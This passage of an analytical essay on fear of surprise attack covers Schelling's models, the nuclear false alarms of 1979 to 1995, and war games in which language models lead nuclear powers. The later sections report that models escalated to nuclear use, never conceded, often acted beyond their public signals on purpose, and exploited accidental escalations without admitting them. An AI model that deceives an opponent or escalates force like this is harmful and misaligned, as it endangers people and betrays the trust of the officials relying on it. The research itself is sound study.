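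Fighting immediately is worth 2*P* − *C* to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most the whole first prize, worth 1, because the declining player will not believe a promise to share the second. The theory therefore predicts certain war when 2*P* − *C* is above 1. If, for illustration, *P* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.4, fighting is worth 1.2, so war is unavoidable. If *C* rises to 0.7, fighting is worth 0.9 and a generous first offer can prevent war.

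Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, or when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage, but both effects were much weaker than the theory predicts. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also reduced the number of wars, as did exchanging messages before the game. The messages were not binding, so a purely selfish declining player should have ignored them. Some players may have trusted promises anyway, or made them and felt obliged to keep them. High costs of fighting almost eliminated war if the rising player's first offer was large enough.

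### Sharp thresholds or gradual fear

Schelling's first model predicts that everyone waits or everyone attacks. None of the experiments produced either result, and the attack rates seem closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which people differ in how reluctant they are to attack. Each player may still switch from waiting to attacking at a sharp threshold, but if thresholds or expectations vary among players, the overall attack rate will rise gradually as the danger grows.

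The button games can't show how steep that rise is. The two 2013 studies had the same payoffs but attack rates of 50% and 30%, a difference chance alone would produce about one time in thirty. The later games changed the amounts and other conditions at the same time. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi proposed varying the damage within a single experiment. It would also help to ask each player beforehand how likely he thinks an attack is.

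The stakes were small. The Hokkaido students started with about US$9, and the Monash students left with an average of A$31.50. Larger losses might make people more afraid of being struck or more reluctant to strike, so the small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Students are also an unusual group, and the gap between men and women at Hokkaido (30% against 5%) suggests that the results might depend heavily on who plays, although the 2013 studies found no significant difference between the sexes.

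Anonymity probably made attacking easier, because nobody would learn who had pressed. An attacker therefore didn't risk losing allies or an election, and such political risks are Reiter's main explanation for the rarity of preemptive war. But other features of political life may encourage attacks. In a group version of the game (Song 2023, *Preemptive Strikes or not*), a threat from the other side made players more fearful but did not change how often they attacked. When Song added punishment or leaders to make the groups more lifelike, threatened players tended to attack preemptively.

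Time pressure might matter too. *Aggression, fast and slow* reports four studies with a similar game and concludes that intuition favours defensive aggression. If so, a frightened person who has to respond at once is more dangerous than one who has time to think. But five minutes of discussion did not make the three-person groups peaceful.

These games also lack a warning system. Players know the other person can strike, but they never receive a possibly false warning of an attack or decide how much evidence to require before responding. The experiments are therefore evidence about fear of another person's intentions, but not about the choice of a warning threshold, which is the part of Schelling's second model that matters most for AI-assisted defenders.

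## False alarms and the record of nuclear warning systems

Officers at nuclear warning centres have had to decide many times whether an apparent attack was real, a decision the players in those laboratory games never faced.

By the late 1970s the American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch and ground radars to track the missile some minutes later. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and passed the results to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC). A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one launched from a nearby submarine would take far less.

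Doubtful signals were routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conference calls between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every four days, about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened a "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president.

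Two of the four conferences concerned real objects, and the other two concerned attacks that existed only on screens. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile. William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, told his superior that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

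### Four alarms

| Alarm | What the system reported | How long people had | Who judged it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A mass attack of about 1,400 missiles | NORAD decided in about 8 minutes | Duty officers and senior commanders | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | 2 submarine missiles, then 200, then other changing numbers | Officers had doubts within minutes; the alert lasted about half an hour | Duty officers and senior commanders | The sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed |
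| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | 5 American land-based missiles | At most about 30 minutes | The officer running the satellite centre, then his superiors | Five missiles seemed too few for a real attack |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | One rocket resembling an American submarine missile | Minutes | Warning officers, and possibly President Yeltsin | The rocket flew away from Russia |

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the 1979 alarm occurred when NORAD was testing software with a simulated Soviet attack and the simulation crossed into the live displays. Many other accounts blame a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports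 that crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning. The simulation was realistic, so the officers could not dismiss it from its pattern alone. They checked the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no attack.

The alarm of June 1980 was much less convincing. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, describes how the Pentagon's screens came to show 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear. Three days later the same fault produced another alarm.

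According to Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that some 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

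The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m., while the November one came during morning working hours. If the call came in June, the president's adviser was preparing for retaliation around the time that, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false.

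The Soviet alarm of 1983 came from a satellite system that was only about a year old. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the sun, a satellite and an American missile field lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who ran the centre that checked the satellite data, decided that the alarm was false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Russia Matters, he also mentioned that the ground radars had detected nothing. But those radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning, so they would have detected nothing for the first quarter of an hour of a real attack either.

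Petrov's judgement was brave and correct, but at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm before the political leadership decided anything.

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the news never reached the Russian warning crew. To them, the rocket's path resembled that of a missile meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his "nuclear briefcase", which connects the president to his commanders.

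Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects accounts that range from a near nuclear war to a publicity stunt. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. The Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the story reminded the world that Russia was still a nuclear power.

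### Preparing to fight and deciding to fight

Less than two minutes after the first false display of June 1980, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. It did so even though it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground were easy to destroy. In effect, SAC needed very little evidence to protect its aircraft and much more to use them. Schelling hoped warnings would produce this kind of response.

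Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. An official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

In Schelling's second model, fear lowers the warning threshold. The false alarms of 1980 raised it at SAC, which told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, at least under most conditions. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

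In the late 1970s the United States gave more weight to the option of launching its missiles while an attack was under way, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union began to prepare a similar option. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the American change weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

Soviet air defence is the clearest case of fear making a military quicker to use force. In April 1983 American navy aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific, and a fighter pilot in the region later said that a commission had berated his regiment for not stopping them. On 1 September the same pilot shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet forces had not established whether it was a civilian aircraft. A false alarm can therefore lead to an attack when the target is one aircraft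 and the officers expect no nuclear retaliation.

### RYaN and the search for early signs

The Soviet programme RYaN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to detect preparations for an American first strike. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov justified it at a secret KGB conference in May 1981 by saying that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. Soviet leaders' fear grew as NATO prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. These missiles could reach Soviet territory in under ten minutes and perhaps kill the leadership before it could order retaliation.

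Much of what historians know about the programme comes from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which shared intelligence with the KGB. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents 233 pages of translated Stasi documents. It also discusses a telegram of February 1983 that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, had already made public. The telegram gave the KGB's London office seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to look for evacuation sites, estimate the stocks in blood banks, and watch the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as well as the heads of churches and banks.

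A KGB catalogue from late 1984 lists 292 indicators under five headings: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Officers were to watch activity in the White House car park and note what happened to the most important documents in the US National Archives. More sensible entries included the two aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive thinks the full list makes the programme look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter list did. The KGB created 300 positions to transmit and evaluate the reports.

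Historians know less about how the Soviets scored them. Gordievsky described a large computer model at the Ministry of Defence that weighted military, economic and psychological factors to calculate the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. According to an American intelligence review of 1990, the model set American strength at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. A rating of 60 or more counted as safe and 40 as dangerous, and by 1984 the Soviet rating had supposedly fallen to 45. Historians have not been able to check these figures against the model.

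This kind of score measures relative strength, so a falling score suggests a closing window of opportunity rather than an imminent attack. A government that used the score to judge the risk of a surprise attack could mistake gradual decline for an emergency.

The reports that Moscow received were also distorted. Gordievsky described a "vicious circle" in which the KGB required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. The reports then frightened headquarters into demanding more, so the information reaching the Soviet leadership partly reflected its own fear.

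A long list of indicators makes false alarms easy. The Stasi said it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. Suppose each has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of appearing in an ordinary month for an innocent reason. On average, about 11 will appear each month. If officers search harder and notice twice as many innocent signs, the number rises to about 23, even though the Americans have done nothing new.

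Many indicators also share a cause. An exercise can produce troop flights, unusual communications and busy headquarters at once. Someone who treats these as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the danger.

Some of the people running RYaN saw the problem. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that they needed more precise indicators and had to avoid being deceived. Wolf wrote that analysts had to keep asking whether a development was really a crisis. He also doubted that the Soviet plans for computers would work. Unredacted (2014), a National Security Archive blog, infers from such worries that RYaN increased the danger of war. That is plausible, but intelligence officers' worries about bad reports are weaker evidence than a bad report that nearly caused an attack would be.

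### How close was Able Archer?

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It ran from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. Several details matched signs in RYaN's later catalogue. During the larger manoeuvres that included Able Archer, American aircraft flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. Participants in Able Archer itself put on protective gear against chemical weapons, moved to an alternate headquarters, and used a new format for messages authorising nuclear weapons.

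Gordievsky wrote that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its intelligence officers in Western Europe reporting an alert at American bases, though there was no such alert. The telegrams implied that one possible explanation for the reported alert was that a countdown to a nuclear attack had begun.

Historians and intelligence analysts disagree about what this meant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) states that the exercise almost caused nuclear war. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* traces how American opinion changed. A May 1984 intelligence report dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda. The 1990 review concluded that Soviet leaders really feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and reported that Warsaw Pact forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on high alert. Gates also concluded that the Soviets had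 not been "crying wolf".

The historian Simon Miles replies in his article "The War Scare that Wasn't" that this alert began and ended before Able Archer started. If he is right, the exercise didn't cause the alert.

It is also unclear whether RYaN was working yet. On the day the exercise began, the Stasi filed a report of talks with Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence. According to the summary in the University of Maryland's *Project RYaN*, he had said that work on detecting a surprise attack was continuing but that nobody had made any central decisions. The KGB set up its coordinating division only in July 1984, and the East Germans began systematic collection in 1985. RYaN's computers therefore probably could not have warned of an attack in November 1983. But KGB officers in London had had their list of tasks since February, and alarming telegrams could frighten leaders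 in Moscow even if the computers were not working.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but the evidence that they were about to attack is weak, and historians have produced no document in which they considered a first strike that week. Their fear seems to have made them search harder for signs of an enemy attack without making them ready to launch missiles on those signs alone.

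Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, also helped to keep the situation calm. He noticed unusual activity among Soviet forces and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. He did not know how frightened the Soviets might be. If he had advised raising it, the Soviets could have seen real American preparations during an exercise that simulated nuclear war.

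### Why nobody attacked

Officers ended both American alarms by checking the computers' reports of an attack with satellite and radar stations, which had independent sensors. After June 1980 the command posts also set up permanent voice links so that people could quickly overrule a false display. The Soviet officers of 1983 had fewer ways to check a warning, because only the satellites could detect a missile in the first part of its flight.

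Officers also thought an attack unlikely before any alarm went off. The counts for 1979 and 1980 illustrate why this matters. Suppose a real attack would certainly lead to a threat assessment conference, and conferences without an attack occur at the rate of those years, four in 18 months. If an attack comes on average once in a thousand years, only about one conference in 2,700 will concern a real one. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack that day is 1%, the chance that a conference concerns a real attack rises to about 58%. Further checks could still expose a false alarm, but the officers would begin them believing that the attack was probably real.

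Survivable weapons gave both sides a reason to wait. American submarines at sea could retaliate even if every bomber and land-based missile was lost. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, and Podvig says its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. If so, an alarm like Petrov's could have raised Soviet readiness but not led to a launch.

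It is harder to show that people felt this security. Brzezinski believed the president had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, although the submarines would still have been available the next day. A second-strike force gives leaders more time to decide only if their plans and advisers allow them to wait.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if nuclear weapons had exploded and it had lost contact with the leadership. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch early out of fear of being killed. But it automates much of the process and leaves the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

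Human doubt helped in every case, though not always for reliable reasons. Petrov had been taught that an American attack would be massive, so he doubted an alarm that showed only five launches. If the clouds had produced hundreds of false launches, the same reasoning would have supported the alarm, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

Direct communication between the American and Soviet governments did little to stop these alarms. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. The hotline helped during the Six-Day War of 1967, when President Johnson used it to explain why American carrier aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. But the false alarms ended within minutes, mostly before any leader would have had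 time to use the hotline.

The American and Soviet governments communicated badly after the false alarm of November 1979. Five days later, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans took almost three weeks to reply, and called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, had found the draft reply gratuitously insulting and was disturbed by officials' complacency about false alerts.

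### A robust system or a lucky world

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected a machine error. The four alarms in the table broadly support this view. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides had far more reason to expect an attack, did not start a war either.

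The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. The Soviets held tests in March 1980, less than three months before a failed chip caused that year's alarms. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that the system was badly designed. Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, explains that NORAD got a separate test facility only after the false alarms.

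Although no alarm led to war, the record is too short to settle the argument, just as the record of nuclear crises was too short to rule out a worrying risk in each one. The world would get through four serious alarms without nuclear war 99.6% of the time if each carried a 0.1% risk, and 81% of the time if each carried a 5% risk.

Survivorship makes the record even less informative. If every serious alarm had a 50% chance of causing a war that no historians survived, about sixty out of a thousand worlds would get through four alarms, and historians in all of them would find that sensors and officers' good judgment had prevented disaster every time. Some people argue that our survival is still evidence against so high a risk, while others reply that nobody could have observed the alternative. Even if survival counts as evidence, we can't use it to distinguish a 0.1% risk per alarm from a 5%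 risk.

The details of these alarms are more informative than their outcomes because they show which safeguards worked and which were missing. But most of the serious alarms with detailed records came when neither side expected war that day. A severe crisis could weaken several safeguards at once by making officers quicker to believe an alarm, leaders less willing to wait, and real military movements harder to distinguish from the start of an attack.

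## War games with officials, experts and language models

War games let researchers study a severe crisis without waiting for one. Players read about an invented crisis and decide what to do, and other players or umpires work out the consequences, usually over several turns. Nuclear strategists rely on such games because no two states have fought each other with nuclear weapons.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games are as valuable for showing how and why players decide as for showing what they decide. An observer can see which intelligence reports players dismiss, or whether discussion leads a group towards aggression. But League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that games push players to act more than real life does, and that most organisers run a game only a few times while many things vary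 at once. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one way to address the second problem. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial. The players all had at least ten years of national security experience, but they knew different amounts about how far a rival power relied on AI.

### Players who let machines respond

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes an earlier game in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much freedom to give these systems, and some changed the settings to show the other side how committed they were. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended.

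An opponent normally can't see a side's warning threshold, but RAND's players tried to make theirs visible and use it as a threat. Threatening that machines will retaliate against an attack before humans can stop them becomes more convincing as human control weakens, but the risk that the machines will retaliate against something that isn't an attack also grows. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the other side's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A single exploratory game can show that this sequence is possible, but not how often it would happen.

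In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether such threats influence people, using survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. All respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Some saw a vague warning, some saw an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some saw the same kind of threat with an automated system carrying it out.

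Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. Automation added to this effect in all three samples, but not consistently. It sometimes made a threat more believable, sometimes more effective, and sometimes neither. A government that wants to win a game of chicken may therefore have some reason to automate its nuclear forces, although Schwartz and Horowitz firmly advise against it.

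The public also thought that an automated threat was more likely to end in accidental nuclear use, while the members of parliament saw no significant difference. In a game of chicken, this fear helps the side making the threat, because its opponent can avoid the danger by backing down. But backing down doesn't protect anyone from a launch by mistake, and a higher basic chance of attack can give the other side a reason to strike first. The results cover respondents' willingness to give in, not whether they would want to strike first, so they don't show which effect would be stronger. They do suggest that automated threats have a drawback, since the public favoured more military spending and less nuclear disarmament after an automated threat than after a vague one.

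### The first crises between language models

In 2024 researchers began to let large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, make the decisions themselves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which five models each played eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. The countries could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war. None of the models became less aggressive during a crisis, and all were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons.

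GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive model and the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the kinds they prefer. This training may teach restraint, but a model without it is also worse at following instructions and may just continue the text as a dramatic story.

In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis over Taiwan, in which an American autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the people. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes milder wording from the study itself: the models "can be more aggressive" and changes in the scenario strongly affect them.

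### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, wanted to see what models would do over a longer crisis, in which they could build a reputation and learn about an opponent. He used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The games lasted 329 turns altogether and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning.

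The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The models were given descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Whichever side chose the higher action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game at once.

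In nine games the scenario set no deadline, and play could continue for up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that whoever held more territory then would win. The win counts below leave out games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Average error in predicting the opponent |
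|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Expected 6 points too much aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Expected 55 points too much |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Expected 43 points too little |

Press reports disagree about whether 95% of the games involved nuclear use or only nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert. According to the preprint, both sides signalled in 95% of the games, and in 95% at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* repeats the figure for tactical use and adds that 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

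However, "tactical nuclear use" here covers every action that scores 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats against cities rather than attacks. A model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons, so the share of games in which a model actually struck the enemy with one may be somewhat below 95%, though the models plainly used them often.

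The models hardly ever backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made opponents retreat. Opponents chose a less aggressive action after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above.

### What the models did when they expected a first strike

One of the seven scenarios is about the fear of surprise attack. According to the prompt, the model's opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, whoever strikes first will probably survive and dominate, and failing to act first "means certain destruction".

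A model that attacks after a prompt tells it that it will certainly be attacked hasn't shown unusual fear, because attacking is the better choice for a side with that belief. Schelling asked where such a belief comes from, and here it comes from the prompt.

The models still responded differently. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 had publicly signalled a "final nuclear warning" for three turns in a row while gradually using more nuclear weapons, and Gemini wrote that the warnings were probably cover for the last preparations for a strike. Gemini took warnings meant to deter as evidence that an attack was coming, as an opponent could have taken the alerts of the 1950s.

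Claude began the same scenario, against Gemini, by offering to return all forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, and that acting on a mistaken report could start the war it was trying to prevent. On the fourth turn it wrote, almost as Schelling had, that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike. Gemini responded to this restraint by de-escalating, but Claude then slowly out-escalated Gemini and won.

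The models also missed attacks. In another deadline game, GPT-5.2 had signalled aggression and then held back so often that by the last turn Gemini expected a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. In the surprise-attack scenario, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

It is unclear how much these written reasons explain the models' choices. The models wrote them before choosing an action, so they were not after-the-fact excuses, but a model can write a sensible analysis and then act on something else. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often correctly described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint and then continued to show restraint.

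### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference, a difference this large would occur about one time in sixteen. It also fought differently, reaching 450 on the ladder in one of the four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. That difference would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

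GPT-5.2 mostly did not act out of fear of being struck. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. Its motive there was closer to that of a state whose window of opportunity is closing. A deadline makes a slow loss final, so the last turn is the last chance to use a weapon that might reverse it.

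Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The twelve games with a deadline include the surprise-attack scenario and one in which defeat means the overthrow of the government, while the open-ended games concern allies' confidence and rising powers. He reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when its prompt said that survival required striking first. That would mean the deadline had a larger effect than the fear, but this comparison is weaker than the others because the tournament's nine open-ended games don't include that scenario.

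### Accidents that nobody admitted

Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more aggressive. The game told the model that the change was an accident but showed its opponent only the resulting action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although they were prompted to consider doing so. Some wrote that they would exploit the reputation for recklessness the accident had given them. Opponents treated accidental escalations as deliberate. After Claude escalated by accident, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias".

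Payne considers this the well-known human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. In these games, though, it may have been a reasonable guess. When Claude acted at the middle and upper levels of the ladder, it exceeded its public signal at least 60% of the time, usually on purpose, so an unannounced escalation was much more likely to be a deception than an accident. Admitting an accident might not have helped, because a deliberate attacker would say the same thing. The models could offer only public statements and had no access to the inspectors Schelling wanted for such cases.

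The games ended in all-out nuclear war three times, and accidents caused two of those wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this result and criticizes how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule. The criticism has merit, because the rule can only make an action more aggressive. The next step after a final warning is all-out war, so any accident at that point would cause it. Real failures can also make an action less aggressive, as when an order doesn't arrive or a missile doesn't launch.

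### The models or the rules of the game

In Schelling's problem both sides do best if neither attacks, whereas in Payne's game any territory one side gains is lost by the other. The rules also reward the side that escalates further, and a successful nuclear attack can end the game before the victim can retaliate. That removes the second-strike forces that gave real governments a reason to wait. Human or machine players who wanted to win might well escalate under those rules.

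League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result by changing the game. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players described their own moves instead of picking from a list, and at first they had no assigned goals. The crisis passed without war, though the players carried out demonstrations of nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, there was still no war, and this time there were no demonstrations. But when they told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

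They infer that the objective may matter more than the model, but stress that a few runs of each version can't establish this. The rules can't explain all of Payne's results either. In his scenario about allied confidence, two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and finished in 16 turns.

Panda and Reddie blame the texts the models were trained on. Writers on nuclear strategy have written a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they express their doubts in private meetings that are not in any model's training data. This explanation is plausible but would be hard to test without training a model on different texts.

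Researchers have started to test the effect of wording more systematically. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds standard sentences to otherwise identical nuclear scenarios, such as one saying that the threat is existential. Experts chose the sentences from theories of escalation instead of searching for the phrasing with the strongest effect, which makes the test harder to rig. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the cultural associations of a language can make a model more restrained, and its subtitle recommends asking in Japanese. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about Greenland with more than 108,000 recorded actions, framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. The game is about pressure between allies and counts harsh words as escalation, so the result may not apply to a nuclear crisis.

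### How much this says about real decisions

None of the players had anything to lose, and the models can't fear death. Payne suggests that human fear may have helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. If he is right, replacing people with models would remove a restraint as well as a source of panic. He also notes that nobody is proposing to let language models decide on nuclear war, and that newer versions would soon replace the three he tested.

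Panda and Reddie go further and argue that we can learn a lot about models, but very little about human crises, from games between models. But if defenders use AI, we also want to know how models behave. A government might ask a model to interpret an opponent's movements or suggest a reply, and the official who reads the answer may have only minutes to judge it. League and Dawson expect teams of officials and models to make future decisions. Games played only by people or only by models don't show how much an official would trust a model's advice.

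The most useful evidence here for such a government is how much a model's behaviour can change with the setting. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have been badly wrong about how it behaves under a deadline. This evidence is useful even if the rules of the game exaggerated every model's aggression, because a real crisis could also come with a deadline and an instruction to win.

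No one has tested whether models show *reciprocal* fear. The one-button comparison that Simunovic and colleagues ran with people would be easy to repeat with language models. Each model would face two versions of one crisis, one in which the opponent can strike first and one in which it cannot. Neither version would assign an objective, and in both, peace would be worth more to each side than victory. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs of one model would be enough for their own experiment on objectives and free-form moves, and this comparison shouldn't need many more.

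## Military warning and response assisted by AI

In Payne's games, the models chose every move. Real armed forces mostly use AI to search satellite images, sort radar tracks and suggest targets, and leave the decisions to people. Even in this role, AI could raise or lower each of five quantities in the theory.

| Quantity | How AI could make first strikes more likely | How AI could make them less likely |
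|---|---|---|
| First-strike advantage | Finds submarines and mobile missiles, so fewer weapons survive an attack | Protects command networks, so retaliation is more certain |
| Accuracy of warning | Makes errors that operators accept without checking | Mistakes fewer harmless events for attacks |
| Time to decide | Guides weapons that radars detect late | Analyses sensor data faster |
| Basic chance of attack | Adds software faults and openings for hackers | Prevents some accidents and unauthorised launches |
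| Knowledge of the other side's threshold | Moves the threshold into secret software | Turns the threshold into a definite rule, which its owner could announce |

In the numerical examples of Schelling's warning model, halving the value of surprise removed nearly all the risk due to fear, but a better detector sometimes raised the risk. AI may therefore matter most through its effect on the first-strike advantage.

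### Finding the weapons that are supposed to survive

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are good second-strike forces because an enemy can't find them to destroy them. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI is ending this protection by combining data from satellites, drones and hacked phones. He compares this tracking to the phone apps that American car insurers offer. From a car's speed, location and turns, an insurer can learn a customer's habits and even tell whether a teenager is driving. A military could study a missile crew in a similar way.

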